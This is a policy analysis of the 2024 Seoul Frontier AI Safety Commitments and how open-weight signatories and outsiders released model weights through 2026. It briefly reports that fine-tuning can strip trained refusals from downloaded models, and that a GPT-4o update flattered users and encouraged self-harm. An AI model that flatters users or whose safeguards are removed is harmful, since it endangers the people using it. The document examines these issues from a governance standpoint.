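# Open-weight developers and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: who signed, who did not, and what they did about releasing model weights

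## What did companies promise at Seoul, and does the promise cover the release of weights?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI companies to manage the most severe risks of their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit they hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at the start. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported the addition of the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

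Each signatory promised to publish a document stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and to withhold any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Some signatories keep their models on their own computers and sell access, while others publish the models themselves for anyone to download. The pledge uses the same text for both groups and has no clause about publishing models, so how it applies to published models depends on how one reads a few general words, chiefly "deploy" and "frontier".

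### Weights and open release

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which are adjusted repeatedly during training until the model produces useful outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release advanced models, describes weights as the parameters that capture what a model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, or change how it behaves by training it further, which is called fine-tuning.

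The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options from fully closed to fully open. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own product or through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. People often call such models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are, because most developers withhold the training code and data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. These differences matter less for safety than they do to programmers and lawyers, because a downloaded model runs the same way whatever its licence permits.

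The practice has benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let universities, small firms and developers in poorer countries build on models they could not afford to train. Users with sensitive data can run the model on their own machines, and outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues write that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

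A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

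A developer that publishes weights also cannot see how people use them. With a closed model, the company can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and shut accounts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the signatory Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), acknowledges that a developer loses these controls once it publishes the weights, and can neither observe misuse nor trace a particular case back to its source.

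Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can reverse this. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples is enough, and even harmless training data can accidentally weaken the refusals. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove, because the user can choose not to run them. People who want to misuse a model don't all need the skill to remove its safeguards, because one competent team can do it and post the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

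*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models with safeguards added after training. However, a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that Tse and colleagues think the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Still, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious.

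### The three outcomes and eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) archives the full text, which has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three headings called outcomes, and a few explanatory notes. In the preamble, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

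A safety framework is a company document that sets risk thresholds and states what the company will do when a model reaches them. The research non-profit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first trial of such a policy to September of that year. Most frameworks rely on conditional promises. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a company might promise that if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the company will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The "if" part is the threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires safeguards, withholding or a halt.

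Outcome 1, on managing risk, takes up five of the eight paragraphs. Paragraph I commits the companies to assessing a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment should consider the context of deployment and how well mitigations reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". Paragraph II commits them to setting thresholds for severe risks that would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to monitoring how close a model is to crossing them. Paragraph III commits them to explaining how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risk within the thresholds.

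Paragraph IV contains the strongest commitment. If a model reaches a threshold, companies may continue to develop and deploy it only if they judge that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In Paragraph V, they commit to keep investing in their ability to do all this, including processes to "assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigations" and to find further ones as needed.

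The remaining paragraphs cover accountability and transparency. In paragraph VI (Outcome 2), the companies commit to assigning internal roles and resources to meet the first five commitments. Under Outcome 3, they commit to reporting publicly on implementation (paragraph VII) and explaining how outsiders help assess risks and adherence (paragraph VIII). Both duties are weak. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Paragraph VIII asks how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that none are.

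### Who sets the thresholds, and who enforces them

Each company sets its own thresholds. The text recommends input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, but only "as appropriate", and no one has to approve the result. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the end of the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Two and a half years after Seoul, however, Tse and colleagues wrote that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated".

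The Seoul commitments have no enforcement mechanism. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is officially labelled "guidance" and names no inspector or penalty. It also allows the companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they give their reasons in public. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, welcomed the pledge in the official press release, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. British ministers agreed, at least in principle. In a written answer of January 2025 (UK Parliament, 2025), they promised binding requirements that would build on the voluntary ones. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was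 still asking the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were sufficient or the government was considering statutory ones (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Publicity is the only sanction available for breaking the commitments, and little followed from the one prominent accusation of a breach. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked the government to assess whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Feryal Clark, gave no assessment. She replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and was in discussion with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She gave the same answer to a general question about how the government would ensure that companies honoured the pledge (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In August, 60 British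 lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of having released the model without key safety information (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

Even publicizing a broken promise requires someone to establish that the company broke it, and this is often hard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found their commitments too vague for a reader to tell with confidence whether a company had kept them. The Seoul text itself includes a note that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

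Because the pledge is voluntary, a company can fall short of shared restraint in more than one way. Participation means signing the pledge. Companies on the British government's list are signatories, and all others are outsiders. Non-compliance means signing and then not doing what the pledge requires. For example, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of twenty signatories had published no framework. Free-riding means benefiting from other companies' restraint without exercising it oneself. An outsider can free-ride by publishing the kind of model that signatories hold back, and a signatory can do so by ignoring its promise. But an outsider is not necessarily free-riding, since it may have declined to sign for other reasons and still be careful.

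### Publishing weights as a form of deployment

The Seoul text mentions model weights twice, both times about preventing theft. In the preamble, the companies promise cybersecurity for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and paragraph III gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a mitigation. Neither passage restricts which weights a company may release.

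The omission predates the Seoul summit. In July 2023 the White House obtained similar promises from seven American companies, and the Seoul phrase about proprietary and unreleased weights comes word for word from the document listing them, which is reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). In it, the companies said they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, noted at the time that the announcement didn't address how a company should decide whether to publish weights. It attributed this to differences among the companies, since Meta had published some of its most advanced models while most of the others were reluctant to, sometimes citing the danger of misuse. More companies signed at Seoul, including more developers with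 an interest in open release, so agreement on this point was presumably no easier to reach.

The open-weight developers that signed did not seem to think the pledge would stop them from releasing weights. In the press release announcing it, Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi described her organisation as "committed to open source its large language models", and Nick Clegg of Meta used his statement to promote Llama 3, then the company's newest open model.

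The pledge covers open release only if the word "deploy", which the text leaves undefined, includes publishing a model's weights. The stronger reading is that it does. The Seoul commitments apply to "models and systems" throughout, and a model that anyone can download is fully available to users. A narrower reading would also have an absurd result, because a company would have to withhold a dangerous model from its own supervised chatbot but could still release it to everyone. The glossary of the international report gives the narrower reading some weak support, since it defines deployment as putting an AI system into operational use and separately defines model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study or modify.

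The thresholds in paragraph II apply to risk after mitigation, and a note to the text lets companies consider "deployment contexts" when defining them. Keeping the weights private is itself a mitigation because it lets the company monitor use and withdraw the model. The same model may therefore stay below a threshold when the company offers it through an interface but exceed it when the company publishes the weights. If publication counts as deployment, paragraph IV would then permit the closed release and rule out the open one. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from an engineering perspective, arguing that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and no one can supervise them.

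An open-weight developer can meet some of the duties. Paragraph I requires an assessment before deployment, which the developer can carry out if it tests both the model it plans to publish and what others could turn that model into. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions did not reach its "high" capability threshold. Published weights may even help with Outcome 3, because independent researchers can check a developer's safety claims directly.

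Paragraph III is harder to apply to released weights, because both mitigations it gives as examples lose their effect once the weights are published. "Modifying system behaviours" includes trained refusals, which fine-tuning removes, and security controls for unreleased weights have nothing left to protect. The preamble also commits companies to mechanisms that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images. A closed provider can mark content as it generates it, but someone running a downloaded model can leave the marks out.

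Paragraph V fits open release worst. A company with a closed model can see its mitigations fail and add new ones the same day. An open-weight developer can keep testing its own copy, track altered versions on public hosting sites and learn from the abuse that closed providers report, but Tse and colleagues concede that these methods do not close the gap. Any improved version protects only the people who choose to install it. Paragraph V strictly requires only continual investment, so a developer could claim to honour it by funding research into tamper-resistant safeguards, though that research would not bring a model already in circulation back under a threshold. Because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release, the pledge in practice depends almost entirely on the decision to publish.

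### The footnote on frontier AI

All of these duties apply only to "frontier AI", which a footnote defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The footnote also limits every reference to models in the commitments to frontier models.

Earlier documents defined the models they covered slightly differently. The White House commitments of 2023 covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed that this excluded any model that only matched the best one available, then OpenAI's GPT-4. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 widened the definition to models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", as quoted by Out-Law News. The Seoul text keeps "match or exceed" but drops "today's", so it does not specify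 the date for the comparison.

That date affects which models the pledge covers. Suppose a closed developer releases a model in January that reaches a threshold for biological risk, and protects it with filters and monitoring. By August an open-weight developer has an equally capable model, but the closed developers have moved further ahead. If "the most advanced models" means the most advanced in August, the pledge doesn't require the open-weight developer to assess its model, set a threshold for it or withhold it. The public then receives, without safeguards, the same capability that required them in January. A company that always stays a few months behind the frontier could sign the pledge, comply fully and never have to withhold a model.

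Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about that margin. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a similar range, and *Beyond the Binary* refers to open models catching up in only a few months. During 2025, closed developers reported that their newest models were approaching thresholds or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed them. Given this lag, open-weight models could be expected to reach the same levels soon afterwards.

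An open model that lags the most advanced models overall may also equal them in a dangerous capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological risk, and that open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Whether such models "match" the most advanced ones depends on whether one compares general ability or the particular ability that makes a model dangerous, which the footnote also leaves unspecified.

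On the permissive reading, each company judges for itself how its model compares with the best current models overall. There are good arguments for this reading. The wording is relative, and a rule limited to a handful of leading models spares smaller developers a burden that would serve little purpose. A permissive reader can also argue that releasing a model that trails the leaders carries low marginal risk, meaning it adds little risk beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The notes to the text leave room for that approach by letting companies define thresholds by "estimates of risk" and "other relevant risk factors". Its weakness is that existing closed models are supervised, while downloaded copies are not. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small additions to risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

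The strict reading is based on the purpose of the pledge. Paragraph II is about severe risks, and a model that helps someone make a weapon is no less dangerous because a rival has since released a more capable one. On this reading, a model belongs to the frontier if it matches the leading models in any ability that bears on severe risk, or if it matches the models that were leading when the company signed. The second test would cover nearly every major model since 2024. Zhipu AI has moved some way towards this reading. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI covers open-weight models whose abilities in risk-relevant domains "approach or match" the current frontier, while the Seoul footnote does not include "approach".

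The permissive reading is closer to the footnote's wording, but the strict reading fits better with the rest of the text. Under the Seoul commitments, no one has authority to choose between them, and the company that wants to publish a model also decides whether that model is frontier AI. European law also defines its most regulated class of models by comparison with the most advanced, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, but the European Commission can adjust the thresholds as technology changes.

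The footnote could even affect the duty to publish a safety framework. A signatory with no frontier model might argue that it has nothing to demonstrate and therefore nothing to publish. Several of the original sixteen probably had no model that met the literal definition on the day they signed. But that day's press release weakens this argument, because it said the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" and made no exception for those without a frontier model.

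## Which signatories release the weights of their models?

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Zhipu AI (China), Naver and Samsung Electronics (both South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (both Abu Dhabi). G42 is a technology group, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government research centre.

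Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia joined in February 2025. MLex describes Magic as a Californian firm pursuing artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding, MiniMax as a developer of multimodal models and character chatbots, and 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded, as a specialist in open models. Nvidia designs chips and also trains models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company frameworks, lists the same twenty signatories.

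Most signatories release the weights of at least some of their models. In May 2024, twelve of the twenty had released the weights of a language model, and five of those twelve had released the weights of their strongest model. By late 2026, sixteen had released weights, including nine that had released those of their strongest model.

### The twenty companies at two dates

"Strongest" here means the most capable general-purpose language model that a company has built itself and offers to users. We exclude models still in training and models older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Without that cut-off, OpenAI would count as an open-weight developer in 2024 because of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In the rows marked "none", the name in brackets is a closed model.

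| Signatory | May 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None (Titan) | Strongest (Ergo) |
| Anthropic | None (Claude) | None (Claude) |
| Cohere | Strongest (Command R+) | Strongest (Command A) |
| Google | Weaker only (Gemma) | Weaker only (Gemma 4) |
| G42 | Strongest (Jais) | Strongest (Jais 2) |
| IBM | Strongest (Granite code models) | Strongest (Granite 4) |
| Inflection AI | None (Inflection-2.5) | None (Inflection-3) |
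| Meta | Strongest (Llama 3) | Weaker only (Muse Spark Open) |
| Microsoft | Weaker only (Phi-3) | Weaker only (Phi-4) |
| Mistral AI | Weaker only (Mixtral 8x22B) | Strongest (Mistral Large 4) |
| Naver | None (HyperCLOVA X) | Weaker only (HyperCLOVA X SEED) |
| OpenAI | None (GPT-4o) | Weaker only (gpt-oss) |
| Samsung Electronics | None (Gauss) | None (Gauss 2) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Strongest (Falcon) | Strongest (Falcon-H1) |
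| xAI | Weaker only (Grok-1) | Weaker only (Grok-2) |
| Zhipu AI | Weaker only (ChatGLM3) | Strongest (GLM-5.3) |
| Magic (joined 2025) | None (LTM) | None (LTM) |
| MiniMax (joined 2025) | None (abab 6.5) | Strongest (MiniMax M3) |
| 01.AI (joined 2025) | Weaker only (Yi-1.5) | Weaker only (Yi-1.5) |
| Nvidia (joined 2025) | Weaker only (Nemotron-3 8B) | Strongest (Nemotron 3 Ultra) |

The evidence for late 2026 is strongest for Meta, Mistral and Amazon, which themselves announced major releases between October and December. The classifications of Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung, TII, xAI and 01.AI are based on well-known models from 2025 or earlier, so a newer release could change any of them.

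The 2024 classifications of IBM and Microsoft are also debatable. IBM released the weights of its Granite code models in May 2024 but kept some general-purpose Granite models exclusive to its own platform. Microsoft ran its main products on OpenAI's closed models but released its own best-known models, the small Phi series. It counts as a company that released only weaker models if Phi is considered a sideline.

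The placings ignore licences, which differ a good deal. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) notes that gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while MiniMax M3 requires a separate agreement above $20 million a year. Some licences, including those for Llama, Muse and MiniMax M3, have acceptable-use policies. Lambert says courts have not tested many of these terms.

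### Seven companies opened up and one pulled back

OpenAI, Naver and Amazon had released no weights that count here when they signed, but all three have released some since. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, though its flagship GPT models remain closed. The blog post *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models* (O'Claire, June 2026) lists nothing newer from OpenAI than its open models of 2025. Naver published smaller versions of its HyperCLOVA X model in 2025.

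Of the signatories, Amazon moved furthest toward releasing weights. On 1 December 2026 it published the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls it the first open-weight model that Amazon has developed internally. Amazon had previously offered more limited access through Nova Forge, which it describes as a service that gives customers access to saved versions of its Nova models from different stages of training so that they can mix in their own data. Nova Forge is not an open-weight release, because only its customers get access.

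It is less certain whether Ergo is Amazon's strongest model. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with twelve models from other companies but none from its own Nova family. However, Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tests that Amazon had kept out of the training data. It would be odd for Amazon to promote Ergo so heavily while holding back a much better model, but Meta did something similar in October.

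Mistral, Zhipu and Nvidia already released weights in 2024 but kept their best models closed. Mistral sold its top model, Mistral Large, only through an interface and released the weights of the smaller Mixtral. Zhipu did the same with GLM-4 and the smaller ChatGLM3. By late 2026 both companies had released the weights of their flagships. Mistral published those of Mistral Large 4, which it calls its flagship, in October 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it was the top open-weight model on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. An Amazon product notice lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 550 billion parameters.

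MiniMax was already an open-weight developer when it joined the pledge. It had no open model in May 2024, when the first companies signed, but it published its first large open-weight model, MiniMax-01, in January 2025, a few weeks before its name appeared on the list.

Meta is the only company that moved the other way. When it signed, anyone could download the best model it offered, Llama 3. In October 2026 it announced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and a few days later released the weights of the less capable Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks the open model is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Muse Spark 1.3 was already out.

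Comparing only two dates misses some changes in between. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the October release as a return to open weights after a closed period. Mistral Large 4 was closed for its first weeks, while Mistral offered a public preview and trained the model further before releasing the weights. They were not yet available when Lambert wrote about the model on 17 October. A company can therefore change groups within a month, and a model that is closed at launch may later be opened.

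Companies gave largely commercial reasons for releasing weights. Amazon said customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. Mistral presented Large 4 as a foundation for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that an organisation or country controls itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) cited the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home. Signing the Seoul commitments evidently did not deter these companies from releasing weights, but the dates alone do not show whether it made any of them more careful.

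### A company's strongest model may be modest

The three groups rank each model against the company's other models, so they are a poor guide to how capable the published weights are. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100, GLM-5.3 scored 44.3, Mistral Large 4 39.4, Muse Spark Open 28.1 and Nemotron 3 Ultra 4.1. Meta's second-tier model thus did far better than Nvidia's best. Amazon designed the test and its model came first among the open ones, so the exact scores deserve some caution, but a gap as wide as the one between Meta's and Nvidia's models is unlikely to be an artefact.

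Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on the same test. How close open models come to closed ones depends heavily on the task. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a benchmark of scientific work, Ergo scored 21.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 70.2.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open model trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general index. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released two months after signing the Seoul commitments, was 71 days behind at launch. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model when it came out in December 2026, was 175 days behind. By this measure, the best American open release was further behind the frontier than Meta's had been in 2024, even though more signatories were releasing their best models.

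The top open-weight model overall in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has not signed the commitments. It was 93 days behind the best closed models. Lambert wrote in mid-October that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection. Some Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, are signatories, so developers do not divide into Western signatories and Chinese non-signatories.

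Signatories also distribute weights that they did not produce. People can download Meta's Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face and from the platforms of three other signatories (Amazon SageMaker, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry). Amazon was hosting other developers' open models before it had one of its own. eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* lists Mistral, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and MiniMax among the suppliers, as well as Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen, which did not sign the pledge. The Seoul text does not specify whether hosting another company's model counts as deploying it. If it does, Amazon would have to assess a frontier model from Moonshot before offering it, and withhold it if the risk were too high.

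### How the governments assembled the list

Most of the original signatories had attended the previous summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, said there would be about 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), forty of the organisations that came were companies or industry bodies, and twenty of those had their headquarters in the United States.

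Fourteen of the sixteen original signatories appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of attendees at Bletchley. TII is among them, though the list puts it under academia and civil society. The two newcomers at Seoul were G42 and Zhipu. Of the four companies that joined in 2025, only Nvidia had been at Bletchley.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of the sixteen signatories had earlier agreed to deepen access to their future models before release. It describes those eight as a Western-centric group.

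Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit but never signed the Seoul commitments, though MLex notes that both have invested in MiniMax and that Zhipu has backing from Tencent and from Alibaba companies. Stability AI and Databricks, two Western companies that publish weights, also attended but are not on the list of signatories.

In its press release on the pledge, the UK government did not give criteria for choosing the sixteen companies or say whether any had declined. It called them "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which does not explain the selection very well. The list included Inflection AI, although Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, two months earlier. It omitted Alibaba, whose Qwen models were already among the best-known open models.

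The additions of February 2025 are also hard to explain. The UK government's page for the commitments says only that more organisations had agreed to them. MLex noticed the change three days before the Paris summit opened and asked the British technology ministry for comment, but the ministry did not respond. Neither the press release nor MLex's report says whether the governments or the companies made the first approach.

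The press release is much clearer about why the hosts were pleased with the list. Its headline refers to companies "spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East", and its text names Zhipu and TII before listing all sixteen signatories. It says the signatories represent the world's two biggest AI powers, the United States and China. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called it a world first for companies from so many parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments. South Korea's minister of science, Lee Jong-ho, said that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone.

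Only one Chinese company, a start-up, signed at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that most of the leading Western companies had signed, while most Chinese companies were conspicuously absent. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, bringing the Chinese total to three.

Five of the seven signatories from outside the United States published weights, including Zhipu and TII, the two that the hosts highlighted. The others were G42, Cohere and Mistral. If the governments had insisted on a clause restricting open release, they would have risked losing the companies that made the list international. This gave them a strong incentive to avoid the subject, though no published account shows that they considered such a clause and dropped it for this reason.

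### What it cost to sign in May 2024

The pledge required little immediate work from some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind had published one a few days before the summit. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said in the press release that the pledge would promote practices like her company's framework. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the rest had about nine months to write a framework before the Paris summit. Several of them never wrote one.

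In return, the signatories received favourable publicity from two governments. The press release quoted a representative from each of the sixteen companies except Mistral, Naver and Samsung.

Signing did not subject a company to binding domestic rules in the near term. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, told the Financial Times that voluntary agreements had been working and that it was too early to consider legislation, according to *big ai companies sign safety pledge* (2024). A company that wanted to avoid regulation could reasonably have seen the pledge as support for its position. But Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said in the same article that the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. If he was right, the companies were accepting heavier obligations later on.

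The commitments could require an open-weight developer not to release its flagship model if the model was dangerous, which would be a real sacrifice. Critics at the time thought the promises too vague to demand any sacrifice, and Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop told Infosecurity Magazine that the pledge felt like "a classic case of empty promises". That was too harsh, but in May 2024 the sacrifice was still hypothetical. Not all the companies had set their thresholds, and few people thought that a model like Llama 3 or Falcon was close to helping someone build a weapon. An open-weight developer could sign without changing its release plans for that year.

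## Which capable open-weight developers stayed outside?

Signing the Seoul commitments required little of an open-weight developer in May 2024, yet some of the most capable ones never signed. The most important of these are three Chinese companies. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family of models. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up known for its chatbot Kimi.

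The table below lists them with six other outsiders. It covers only language models newer than ChatGPT and gives only some later releases. The last column shows which companies signed a similar pledge that a Chinese industry body launched in December 2024.

| Outsider | Open weights by May 2024 | Later open-weight releases | Signed the Chinese pledge in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | V3, R1, V4, V4.1-Flash | Yes |
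| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 | Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | None | Kimi K2, K3, K3.1 Pro | No |
| Tencent | None | Hunyuan-Large | Yes |
| Baidu | None | ERNIE 4.5 | Yes |
| ByteDance | None | Seed-OSS | Yes, through a subsidiary |
| StepFun | None | Step-3 | No |
| Xiaomi | None | MiMo | No |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMo | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | No (American) |

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

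DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V2 about two weeks before the Seoul summit. The model was a serious competitor to Llama 3, but few people outside the industry had heard of the company. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* shows how quickly DeepSeek rose. The article averages four benchmarks and scales the scores so that the best result in each period is 100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's closed GPT-4o.

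DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, followed on 20 January 2025 and made the company famous. DeepSeek has released models steadily since then, including a preview of V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September (DeepSeek, 2026). V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and an MIT licence that permits commercial use (Franzen, 2026).

Alibaba was already an established open-weight developer when the governments drew up their list. It had been publishing Qwen weights since August 2023, and by May 2024 the largest Qwen1.5 model had 110 billion parameters. In a 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer rated Qwen 2.5 above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks. Qwen 3.5 came out on 15 February 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

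Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, including several it sells under the name Max. In July 2026 it previewed Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that the investor Tunguz (2026) counted among the open releases expected that summer.

Moonshot had released no weights when the summit opened. In January 2025 it announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, but published only a technical report and kept the weights, although Singer describes the model as open source. Moonshot released its first large open-weight model, Kimi K2, in July 2025, fourteen months after the summit.

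A year later Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within three days, heavy demand had used up its computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that this shortage is one reason to give the weights away, since other companies can then run the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could. A commitment to withhold weights would hurt such a company more than it would hurt a firm with spare computing capacity.

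Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so it had twelve days to watch how people used the model before it lost that ability.

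### The other outsiders

Most of the other Chinese developers that did not sign had no open language model in May 2024. Tencent released Hunyuan-Large that November, and Singer reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark considered it world class by some measures. Baidu and ByteDance had built their businesses on closed models and did not release significant open ones until 2025. StepFun and Xiaomi also released their first significant open models that year.

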